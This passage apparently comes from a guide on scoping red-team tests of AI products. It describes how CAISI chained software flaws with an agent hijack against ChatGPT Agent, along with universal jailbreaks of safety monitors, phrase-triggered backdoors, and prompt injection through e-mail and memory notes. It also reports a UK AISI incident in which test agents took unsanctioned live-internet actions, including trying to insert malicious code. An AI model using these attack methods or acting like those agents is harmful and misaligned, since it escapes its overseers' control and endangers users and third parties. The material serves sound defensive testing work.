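A real attacker can combine several rows of the table. CAISI did this in 2025 against ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's product that browses websites and carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) gives the fullest account.

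OpenAI and CAISI began this work in July 2025. CAISI assembled a team with expertise in cybersecurity and the security of AI agents. The team used early access from OpenAI to learn how the product was built, and later attacked the version released to customers.

The team found two new security vulnerabilities of the traditional software kind. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to bypass OpenAI's protections, remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session, and impersonate the user on other websites they had logged in to. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other security measures built into the product blocked their use.

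After further analysis, the team got around those measures by combining the software flaws with an agent hijack. The combined attack also got past several AI-based protections and worked about half the time. The team used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the vulnerabilities. CAISI reported the attacks immediately, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

A test of the model alone could have shown that hidden instructions sometimes hijacked it. But the two software flaws were outside the model, so the testers would have had no reason to connect a hijack with remote control of the session. A conventional software test might have found both flaws but judged them unexploitable, as CAISI itself first did. Two separate teams could have run these tests competently and still missed the attack, unless someone compared their findings.

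The same thing could happen with the e-mail assistant. Suppose its file viewer has a flaw that is dangerous only if someone already inside the customer's account opens a particular kind of link. The assistant is already inside, and a stranger may be able to send an e-mail that gets it to open the link. A software tester who considers only whether the stranger can get into the account might rate the flaw as minor. Testers should therefore keep a list of flaws that seem unexploitable and review it after every successful hijack.

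If an attack succeeds 50% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who can try four times has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once.

The account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting the cooperation as a success. CAISI (2025) confirms in a short statement that it worked with OpenAI to identify security issues, and refers readers to the company for details of the improvements that followed. OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of attempts behind the 50% figure or the time the team spent.

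Other testers had attacked ChatGPT Agent too. VentureBeat lists attacks by target, giving a 33% rate for hidden instructions on web pages and an undisclosed rate for cloud documents. It also lists chains of actions across several sites that could compromise a whole session. It reports that FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, found only three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours but worried that the product relied heavily on monitoring, which could be a single point of failure. A product can go through a good deal of testing and still contain a chain like CAISI's, though these results don't show how often an average test misses one.

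According to CSET, which held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024, most red-teaming exercises have tested individual models in isolation, partly because testers have limited time. Those exercises could not have found a chain like this one.

### Testing single components and the whole platform

A component test measures how well one part of the product works, such as the e-mail assistant's outgoing filter, while a platform test measures whether an attacker can cause harm with every defense running. The testers' accounts need to be treated in opposite ways in the two tests.

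A company that wants to know how hard its outgoing filter is to evade should exempt the testers' accounts from bans. If it banned each account after the third suspicious message, the testers would spend most of the week opening new accounts, and a weak filter could look strong because they barely got to attack it. Clymer and colleagues point out that constant bans leave red teamers less time to look for weaknesses and make the results more volatile.

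The exemption creates a different error, because a real attacker would have to deal with the bans. In Clymer and colleagues' design, the system tells red teamers each time it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their score, so they still have a reason to be careful. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. Experts estimate the cost of illegal methods the team can't use, presumably including stolen identity documents.

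If the main team beats the filter in 10 hours but would have lost four accounts along the way, and each account takes 5 hours to replace, the attack would take a real attacker about 30 hours. This estimate holds only if the attacker can always get another account and nobody repairs the weakness in the meantime. Clymer and colleagues suggest evaluating rapid repairs separately.

Only a platform test can show whether the defenses work together. The testers should open accounts and pay as any new customer would, with no exemptions. The staff who watch the alerts should not know which accounts belong to the testers. If the company puts those accounts on a list of approved testers, staff may ignore the behavior they are supposed to catch. A few managers must know, under rules of engagement set out in the contract. The testers record how many attempts they make before triggering an alert, how long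 staff take to act on it, and what an attacker could steal in the meantime.

UK AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards with account bans disabled. Its late attacks triggered so many moderation flags that OpenAI expected a real attacker would eventually be banned. That inference is reasonable, but confirming it requires a test with bans enabled.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) studies attackers who split a harmful task into requests that look harmless one by one. The defense it evaluates tracks a user's activity across sessions, assuming the provider can tie that activity to a stable identifier, such as an account. An attacker who spreads the requests over several accounts may evade this defense. The paper suggests making throwaway identities harder to get, such as through stronger identity or payment checks. A platform test should allow testers more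 than one account if the attacker they are imitating could get several.

Testing components first makes sense because their failures are easier to find and fix. The red-teaming guide from Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, similarly puts attacks on individual prompts before attacks on the entire system. A buyer who can afford only one kind of test should usually choose the platform test, because it comes closest to what an attacker will face.

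### The phases of OWASP's red-teaming manual

On October 20, 2026, OWASP released a manual that arranges this work into a sequence. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) covers models, applications and agents in eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described each phase in July, when the draft was open for public comment. Applied to the e-mail assistant, they look roughly like this:

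1. **Planning.** The customer and the testers agree on objectives, the skills the team needs and the rules of engagement.
2. **Reconnaissance.** The testers learn what they can about the assistant's design and defenses. They may be able to infer which family of models it uses from the way it refuses requests.
3. **Surface mapping.** They chart every point where someone can reach or influence the assistant, how data moves through it and which safeguards stand in between.
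4. **Exploitation.** They attack, through hidden instructions in mail and files, for example.
5. **Persistence.** They check whether a successful attack survives the end of a session, perhaps in the assistant's notes, and whether it can lead to actions that the assistant should not take.
6. **Impact assessment.** They work out which data the attack exposed and how far the damage could spread.
7. **Reporting.** They score the findings in a way that others can reproduce.
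8. **Remediation.** The company fixes the flaws, adds the successful attacks to its routine tests and sets up ways to detect them.

OWASP already had a guide to the subject, announced in January 2025, that covered everything from flaws in models to problems in how companies connect them to other systems (OWASP, 2025). The most useful parts of the newer manual for someone writing a scope are surface mapping and persistence.

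Testers map the product after reconnaissance, so they may discover surfaces that nobody listed during planning. If they learn in the first week that the assistant reads calendar invitations, a fixed scope would prevent them from testing the invitations. The contract could reserve a fifth of the testing time for such discoveries.

The map also marks trust boundaries, the points where material from a less trusted source enters a part of the system with more authority. In the e-mail assistant, one boundary is where a stranger's message reaches a model that can send mail in the customer's name. Another is where the model writes a note that it will later treat as its own knowledge. A tester can find chains more systematically by asking what would happen if the material crossing each boundary were hostile than by going through the surfaces one at a time.

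If a product stores information between sessions, testing should span several days, because a one-afternoon test would miss an attack that plants a note on Monday and takes effect on Thursday.

### Common scoping errors and how to spot them

The most basic error is to test the licensed model and present the result as a test of the product. Such a report gives the model's name and version but not the version of the e-mail assistant, and its only evidence is prompts and replies. A buyer should look for records of what the assistant did, such as mail it sent or calendar entries it changed.

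Testers may also have access to the whole product but attack it only through the chat window. If every example in the report starts with a user typing, the testers probably never tried an attack by a stranger who sends an e-mail. Readers could check this if the report gave the number of attempts on each surface.

Red-team reports often use phrases such as "sophisticated adversary" or "real-world techniques" instead of defining the attacker. The report should include how many hours the testers had, what they knew at the start, and whether they could practice on an account of their own.

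Some reports are presented as covering the whole platform even though the testers' accounts were exempt from monitoring or bans. A strong sign of this is that two or three accounts sent thousands of attacks without triggering an alert, suspension or ban. Either the company exempted those accounts or its monitoring failed badly, and the buyer needs to know which.

Separate reports on the model and the software suggest that nobody looked for attacks that combine flaws in both, especially if the software report ends with a list of flaws marked "informational" or "unexploitable". The buyer can ask whether anyone retried those flaws from inside a hijacked session.

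A scope can also be too broad. If the two testers spread their 600 attempts evenly over the nine surfaces in the table, each surface gets about 67. An attack that works once in fifty tries would have roughly a one-in-four chance of never succeeding in that many attempts. The report could then mark all nine surfaces as passed on very little evidence. A buyer who can't pay for more testing would do better to choose the three or four surfaces where a successful attack would do the most harm, and have the report list the others as untested.

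## Choosing between black-box, gray-box and white-box access

How much a tester learns from 67 attempts on one surface depends on the feedback after each one. With an ordinary account on the e-mail assistant, a tester sees only that an attack failed. If the company also shows which defense stopped it, the tester can aim the next attempt at that defense. However, this requires the company to share secrets, such as how its filter works, and gives the tester information that ordinary attackers don't have.

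*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) made the first full case against audits that rely on outputs alone. Casper and colleagues compare black-box testing to judging a program without reading or changing its code. In 2021, when Google lobbied the European Union on the draft AI Act, it argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

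Their list of techniques, together with the benefits and risks that Charnock and colleagues describe, gives a rough comparison of the three levels:

| Access | What the tester receives | Tests it makes possible | Errors it reduces | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | An account or a programming connection, with inputs and outputs only | Fixed test sets, handwritten attacks, automated trial and error, attacks first found on other models | Wrong beliefs about how the finished product behaves | Little that a customer could not learn |
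| Gray-box | Some hidden information or controls, such as design documents, filter verdicts, token probabilities or a version without some safeguards | Attacks on one defense at a time, searches guided by scores, more precise estimates | Flaws missed because another defense happened to hold, and wrong guesses about why an attack failed | Ways around the safeguards, private instructions, clues to the model's design |
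| White-box | Weights, activations and architecture | Attacks computed from the weights, changes to the model's internal state, retraining, study of what the model represents | Missed rare failures and hidden abilities | The model itself, as well as everything above |

### Why outputs alone cover so little

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible 100-word e-mails. Even the tiny fraction that make sense are far too many to try, so testers have to guess which messages matter. Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding failures that typical test sets miss.

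A backdoor is the clearest example of what black-box testing can miss. Suppose someone tampered with the model's training so that it obeys the sender of any e-mail containing one odd phrase. On other messages, the model behaves exactly like a clean one, so a tester who never uses the phrase gets no hint that the backdoor exists, even after 600,000 attempts.

Casper and colleagues point out that any guarantee based on queries depends on further assumptions. One common assumption is that the test messages resemble those the product will receive. That is reasonable for a customer's ordinary mail, but an attacker looks for a message the testers did not think of.

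Some of these messages look like gibberish that a person would almost never type by chance. Algorithms with access to a model's weights can compute them, but an attacker without the weights can use them too. Casper and colleagues note that people found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on a model with public weights and then trying them on the proprietary one. This is another reason to let black-box testers bring attacks developed elsewhere.

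Black-box testers also can't see which part of the product stopped an attack. If the assistant doesn't forward a contract, the model may have ignored the hidden instructions, or it may have obeyed them and the outgoing filter blocked the message. A company that can't tell the difference might later relax the filter in response to customer complaints, removing the only defense that worked.

### What a partial view adds

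A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A black-box tester sees only the chosen tokens, while a tester with access to log-probabilities (the logarithms of those probabilities) also sees how likely each chosen token was.

Consider a simplified assistant that decides with a single token whether to send a message or ask the user first. Testers give it 100 hostile e-mails, chosen at random from a large collection. The true probability of sending is 2% for half of the collection and 10% for the other half, so the average is 6%.

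If the testers run each e-mail once and count the failures, each result is a yes or a no, with a variance of 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in their estimate, is √(0.0564 / 100), or about 2.4 percentage points. If they read the probabilities instead, the only randomness comes from which e-mails they chose. That variance is 0.04² = 0.0016, so the standard error falls to 0.4 percentage points. They would need about 3,500 e-mails to get the same precision by counting failures.

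The gain is smaller if the assistant reasons at length before it decides, because each run of reasoning can lead to a different probability. The probabilities also don't account for the outgoing filter, which acts after the model. So log-probabilities are more useful for measuring how often a model makes a particular mistake than how often an attack on the whole product succeeds.

Access to the filters and monitors also shortens the search for an attack. Suppose an attack has to get past the model's own training, a monitor and the outgoing filter, and the testers have 20 ideas for each defense, only one of which works. If they can't see each defense's verdict, they may have to try up to 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 combinations, because an attack that gets past two defenses looks the same as one that gets past none. If they can see each verdict, they can work on one defense at a time and need at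 most 60 attempts. The saving is smaller in practice, because a change that gets a message past the monitor may also make the filter more likely to block it. A numerical score helps even more than a verdict, because it shows whether a failed attempt came close.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the two government institutes tested the classifiers that guard its Claude models. Anthropic gave the institutes classifier scores, documents on the design of its safeguards, and versions of its models that ranged from unprotected to fully protected. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected version and refine it against progressively stronger defenses. The documents helped them choose where to look. Their findings included a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on many prohibited requests without being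 redesigned for each one. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response, because patching only that attack would have left the underlying weakness in place.

### What the full internals add

A tester who has the model's weights can compute gradients, which show how a small change in any part of the input would affect the output. The tester can then move toward a successful attack step by step instead of guessing. This works best on images, because pixels, unlike words, can be changed slightly, but researchers have found ways to approximate it for text. Testers can also alter the values inside the model as it runs, since some failures are easier to trigger that way than with any prompt. Or they can retrain the model on a few examples to see whether abilities that safety training suppressed come back.

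White-box access can also provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only look for pandering in the conversations they collect. White-box access also lets them test whether the model's internal activations differ between conservative and liberal users. If no classifier can tell the two groups apart from those activations, the model is unlikely to treat them differently. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and still under development.

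Most of the evidence for white-box testing comes from models with public weights. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried it on a closed model. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks are competitive against language models, and that human-written prompts are among the most effective. The argument for white-box tests of commercial models therefore depends more on their potential than on their findings so far.

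A developer can allow many of these tests without handing over the weights. The testers run their analyses on the developer's servers and receive the results, but can't copy the model. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. The e-mail company can't arrange even this by itself, so its customers would have to ask whether the model's developer has allowed such a test.

### Two meanings of "gray-box"

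A buyer can't tell from the term "gray-box test" in a report what the testers saw. In security, "gray-box" means partial knowledge of the system, such as login credentials and design documents. In AI evaluation, it often means a partial view of the model's internals. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) gives activations and token probabilities as examples, as do Casper and colleagues.

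Casper and colleagues put documents, source code and the developer's own test results in a separate category called "outside-the-box" access. A tester who has read the e-mail assistant's standing instructions but cannot see inside the model has gray-box access in the security sense, but Casper and colleagues would call this black-box access plus some outside-the-box information.

Sources also disagree about reasoning traces. Charnock and colleagues count access to a model's raw reasoning and the ability to switch off classifiers as black-box, but access to the classifiers' responses as gray-box. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes UK AISI as having "extensive grey box access" to a monitor's reasoning, its exact policy wording and live classifier labels. The monitor is separate from the model under test, so OpenAI is using the term in the security sense.

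That sense suits the e-mail assistant better, because most of what the company built is outside the model. But a contract or report should list exactly what the testers received, whatever it calls their access.

### Model access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three choices: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it and how long they have. Their subject is tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a weapon, but anyone commissioning a product test faces the same choices. They combine the three into Access Levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it:

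| Level | Model access | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, versions from different stages of training, a version without safety training, reasoning traces, classifiers on or off | Standing instructions, the model's tools and permissions, topics in the training data, the design and performance of the filters | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
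| AL2 | Retraining on the evaluators' own data, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, classifier responses | Tool configurations and detailed descriptions of in-house test methods | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients and direct access to the classifiers | Full in-house test reports, a breakdown of the training data, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

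The authors call AL1 "black-box model access and minimal information," but a penetration tester would call it gray-box because it includes the standing instructions and the design of the filters. A tester with only a subscription to the e-mail assistant has less than AL1 provides. The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access without saying exactly what that means. The authors believe AL1 is the minimum under the code, but add that the code is open to interpretation.

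Decisions about access, information and time affect one another. Testers with three days can't make much use of hundreds of pages of design documents. Log-probabilities can partly make up for a short test because they let evaluators reach a reliable estimate with fewer samples, but retraining a model takes extra time. Information can't fully replace access, since a backdoor is very hard to find through queries even for evaluators who have the full training data.

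Brundage and colleagues want access to depend on how much confidence an audit is meant to provide. They place the best current practice at the lowest of four assurance levels and consider the two highest not yet feasible.

### UK AISI's work with OpenAI

One of the most detailed public accounts of gray-box testing concerns OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. UK AISI began attacking them in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

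ChatGPT Agent had several layers of safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a second model, the reasoning monitor, classified whether a response was safe to show. OpenAI also banned users who tried to get help with biological weapons. UK AISI's team, which combined experts in biosecurity and in attacking AI systems, looked for universal jailbreaks that would defeat these safeguards.

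According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave the testers:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not made public
- "helpful-only" versions of its models, with certain guardrails removed
- its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse
- the reasoning of its safety monitors
- tests with selected safeguards switched off, including account bans, so that they could attack parts of the system separately

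UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week, sometimes with the engineers responsible for a particular problem. OpenAI also built special test configurations in response to UK AISI's findings.

The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's engineering and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies. It also retrained its classifiers to fix particular weaknesses. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks against the monitors, both by hand and with automated attacks, and OpenAI used these jailbreaks to measure and improve the monitors.

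Some of the faults were in the product's configuration, which let harmful content enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. A better monitor may not help if content can take a route the monitor doesn't cover. OpenAI says testing the product from end to end was especially beneficial, so even testers with deep access to the safeguards needed to attack the finished product.

OpenAI's safety documentation for ChatGPT Agent reports results from two red-teaming campaigns. In one, UK AISI started with an earlier model, o3, and an earlier set of safeguards. Over four rounds of attacks and repairs, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI patched all seven. In the other, 16 experienced red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety attacked a version of the product through its web interface before release. They made 179 submissions,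 of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. We can't tell from these results how much the extra access helped, because the two groups differed in skill, time and method, and a submission is not the same as a universal attack.

OpenAI acknowledges that real attackers would not have the monitors' reasoning, details of the safeguards or accounts exempt from bans. It says malicious users would have found some of the failures much harder to reach. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the testers needed in-depth access, including non-public tools and safeguard details. Neither organization says how many of the flaws an outsider with an ordinary account could have found.

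UK AISI had similar access when it tested GPT-5.6 in 2026. It found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI's own automated attacks on the model and its safeguards had used more than 700,000 hours of processor time, and its fixes had reduced the success rate of only one attack, the best it found, from 10% to zero. OpenAI also worked to fix the jailbreaks UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

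OpenAI also gave four private testing organizations a connection to GPT-5.6 that behaved like the product but also showed the monitor's reasoning and the classifier labels. This setup reduces the risk that testers find flaws that exist only in the test version.

### What deeper access can leak

Information that helps a tester can also help a criminal who steals it. Charnock and colleagues are particularly concerned about records of weaknesses in classifiers and ways to bypass them. OpenAI publishes only a summary of its safeguards report for GPT-6 Astra because the full version includes details that could help attackers.

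Access can also expose trade secrets. Log-probabilities may reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture. Evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. With deeper access, someone who sees enough of a model's internal calculations may be able to reconstruct some of its weights without downloading them.

Other industries already manage similar risks. Brundage and colleagues note that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors and penetration testers under controlled terms. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, records of the files each evaluator opens, and on-site rooms for reading documents. For testers who need unrestricted access to a model, Casper and colleagues propose secure facilities on the developer's premises, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections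 of nuclear sites. Tlaie and Farrell also prefer on-site evaluation but consider it unfeasible for now. The remaining option is remote access, which is more exposed to theft and tampering.

These precautions take staff time, and no company can reduce the risk to zero. But a fair assessment would compare auditors with the company's own employees, who already know its secrets. Casper and colleagues think employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI developers regularly try to hire each other's researchers.

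Switching off safeguards can also endanger people outside the test. In July 2026, UK AISI tested AI agents on simulated computer networks with the developers' cyber classifiers off and the internet available. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused to approve it. UK AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm. Internet access and faults in the instructions also contributed, so the incident doesn't show how much of the danger came from disabling the classifiers. OpenAI (2026), whose GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions, said it would review how it assesses requests for lowered safeguards.

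The e-mail company faces a smaller version of the same problem. If it gives testers a copy of the assistant without the outgoing filter, a successful attack could e-mail strangers unless the copy can send only to test mailboxes.

### The case for black-box testing

A black-box test can attack the product as the company sells it, with its current settings and all its defenses running. If two testers with ordinary subscriptions get the e-mail assistant to forward a contract, the company can't blame an unusual test setup. A gray-box copy may differ from the product in unnoticed ways, such as using an outdated filter or having no message limit.

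A black-box test reveals little about the product's design that a subscriber couldn't find out. The company doesn't need to prepare documents or build a special version, so the test is easier to repeat after each update. A buyer can also commission one without help from the model's developer, if the contract and terms of service allow it.

Black-box testing is therefore good for confirming that a flaw is real, but it gives only weak evidence that few flaws remain. The evidence would be stronger if testers with the same time and skill could also see the filter's verdicts and still found no flaws.

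### Whether gray-box findings are realistic

When gray-box testers report a flaw, the company may object that no real attacker would have known enough to find it. OpenAI's admission about UK AISI's test conditions shows the objection is sometimes partly right. But attackers have more time than testers. OpenAI expected that anyone trying to cause severe harm with ChatGPT Agent would need weeks or months.

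In the example with 8,000 combinations, testers who have 600 attempts and can't see the verdicts have a 7.5% chance of finding the one that works. An attacker who tries 100 combinations a day on a practice account will have tried them all in 80 days. Testers who can see the verdicts can find the same flaw within a three-week test.

Secrets also leak. A former employee may remember the standing instructions, or a supplier may lose a copy of the design documents. An assistant that is safe only while those stay secret can become unsafe without any change to the product.

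These arguments have limits, because a stolen document doesn't give an attacker live classifier scores, and extra time helps less if the attacker keeps losing accounts. The testers should therefore repeat each gray-box attack from an ordinary account with every defense switched on, and record how much more effort it takes. If the attack no longer works, the company can reasonably make the repair a lower priority, but it shouldn't dismiss the flaw. CAISI, for example, initially thought the software flaws it had found in ChatGPT Agent were useless to attackers.

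### Putting the rounds in order

The black-box round should come before the gray-box round because testers can't forget what they have read. After the company makes repairs, a tester who hasn't seen the documents should attack the version that customers will use. A buyer who can pay for only one round should usually choose a black-box test to judge a finished product, or a gray-box test to find flaws while the company still has time to fix them.

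In the plan below, two testers work on the e-mail assistant for the first 12 of 15 business days, and a new tester takes over for the last three. This split is an example, and a product with more surfaces would need more time.

| Round | What the testers receive | Question to answer | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Black-box, days 1–4** | Customer accounts and public information, with all defenses on | Can a stranger make the assistant send mail that its user has not approved? | If an attack works easily, repair the flaw before paying for deeper tests. |
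| **2. Gray-box documents, days 5–7** | Standing instructions, mailbox permissions and the in-house team's list of what it tested and skipped | Which routes to a harmful action has nobody tested? | Spend most of the next round on those routes. |
| **3. Gray-box controls, days 8–12** | Filter verdicts, and a copy with the filter and account bans off that can reach only test mailboxes | Which defense stops each attack, and what happens when that defense fails? | If one defense stops nearly everything, add another. Then pause the test for repairs. |
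| **4. Black-box retest, days 13–15** | For the new tester, a customer account and all defenses on, then the steps of the earlier attacks on the last day | Do the old attacks or new variations work on the repaired product? | If any attack works, repair the flaw and repeat this round. |
| **White-box, separate from the 15 days** | Nothing from the e-mail company, which does not hold the weights | Has anyone outside the model's developer examined the model's internals? | Ask the developer for the results and a list of what the testers could see. If no such test exists, record the internals as untested. |

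## Choosing testers whose verdict is independent

The plan for the e-mail assistant calls for two testers for the first 12 days and a new one for the last three days. The e-mail company could choose all three testers, pay them and edit their report before the customer sees it. The testers might still do good work, but the customer couldn't tell whether a report was favorable because the product was secure or because the testers wanted another contract.

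Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that undue influence on a tester can come from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. A customer can't observe this influence directly, but can check the arrangements that make it possible, most of which leave evidence in a contract or an invoice.

### The parts of independence

| Part | What to ask | What would weaken the verdict |
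|---|---|---|
| Selection | Who chose the tester, and from which candidates? | The company sounded out several firms and hired the most accommodating one. |
| Payment | Whose money is it, and can the payer hold it back? | The last installment is due only when the company accepts the report. |
| Scope and method | Who decided what to attack and what counts as a success? | The company supplied the list of attacks. |
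| Publication | Who can change, delay or withhold the report? | The company approves the final text. |
| Future access | Can the company shut the tester out after a bad result? | The company can end access at any time without giving a reason. |
| Other ties | Does the tester invest in, advise or recruit from the company? | The tester also built the filter under test. |

A company's payment to a reviewer is less worrying when the company can't choose the reviewer. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, can require a bank to be reviewed by an outside "skilled person." According to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, the bank always pays, but the regulator may appoint the reviewer.

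A tester's independence is most at risk when the company being tested both chooses and pays the tester. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they were selling. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency would go to another. Strict agencies lost business, which put pressure on agencies to be lenient even without bribes.

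A company's control over scope and method can compromise testers' independence less visibly than payment does. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and criteria instead of just validating the ones a company has picked. Testers may also need to keep their attacks private until they finish. If the e-mail company's engineers can watch every attempt, they can block those particular messages overnight without fixing the underlying weakness. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without such privacy, it is hard to fully trust the evaluators' independence or their results.

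A company can fairly ask to see the report before publication, since testers make mistakes. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. For example, the e-mail company could point out that the testers had attacked version 4.0 instead of 4.1, but it couldn't ask them to change "serious" to "moderate."

Testers who depend on a company for future access can soften their reports even if nobody at the company asks them to. Adan and colleagues draw on the researcher Meredith Whittaker, who argued in 2021 that people who rely on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might end their access. A contract can reduce this pressure by guaranteeing a fixed number of test rounds whatever the results.

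### Consulting, investments and staff moves

In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron collapsed the next year, after it became clear that the accounts Andersen had approved hid large debts. Refusing to approve those accounts would have put $52 million a year at risk. The audit fee alone was a good reason to keep the client happy, so these figures don't prove that the consulting work corrupted the audit.

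The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule that would bar AI evaluators from selling repairs or advice to companies they evaluate. A conflict of interest can bias a verdict in either direction. A firm that built the e-mail assistant's filter has a reason to overlook its weaknesses, while a firm that sells a competing filter has a reason to exaggerate them.

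Staff moves create a similar problem, because a tester who hopes to be hired by the company may not want to embarrass it. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction and mandatory disclosure of financial relationships.

Some ties between evaluators and AI companies never appear in a disclosure form. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the staff of leading AI companies, who often share professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. Even honest evaluators may therefore miss what the company's staff missed.

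### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence on paid inspectors comes from pollution auditing. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment run with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent the results to the regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. Auditors could lose their certification for filing false reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and they reported paying an average of about 24,000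 rupees. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 of them under the ordinary system and put the other 233, chosen at random, under a reformed one with four changes:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor, and the plant had to use it.
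- **A fixed fee from a central pool.** Each audit paid 45,000 rupees, about $900, whatever the auditor found.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to check a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically about ten days later.
- **A bonus for accuracy, in the second year only.** The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

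Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also sent the colleges to back-check a sample of plants under the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had also reported 73% of the plants as being between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. The auditors seem to have invented figures that would pass without attracting attention.

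Across all the pollutants, 29% of readings under the ordinary system falsely showed a plant as compliant. The reform cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since the auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at a plant under the reformed system than at one under the old system. The same firms reported differently under different terms, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

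About six months after the last audit, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator used its harshest penalties in more than 70% of cases where a plant was more than ten times over the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was slightly over.

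The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomized its timing. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years if back-checkers and auditors began to collude.

More frequent checking alone seems to have done less. Duflo and colleagues give preliminary results from a separate trial in a version of the study for one of its funders, the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation. In that trial, government inspectors visited plants about four times a year instead of twice. They issued more citations, but pollution didn't fall significantly.

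### What carries over to red-teaming

A buyer should pay more attention to the terms on which testers work than to their credentials. Gujarat already had certification, workload limits and compulsory rotation for auditors, but these rules didn't stop auditors from making up results under the ordinary system.

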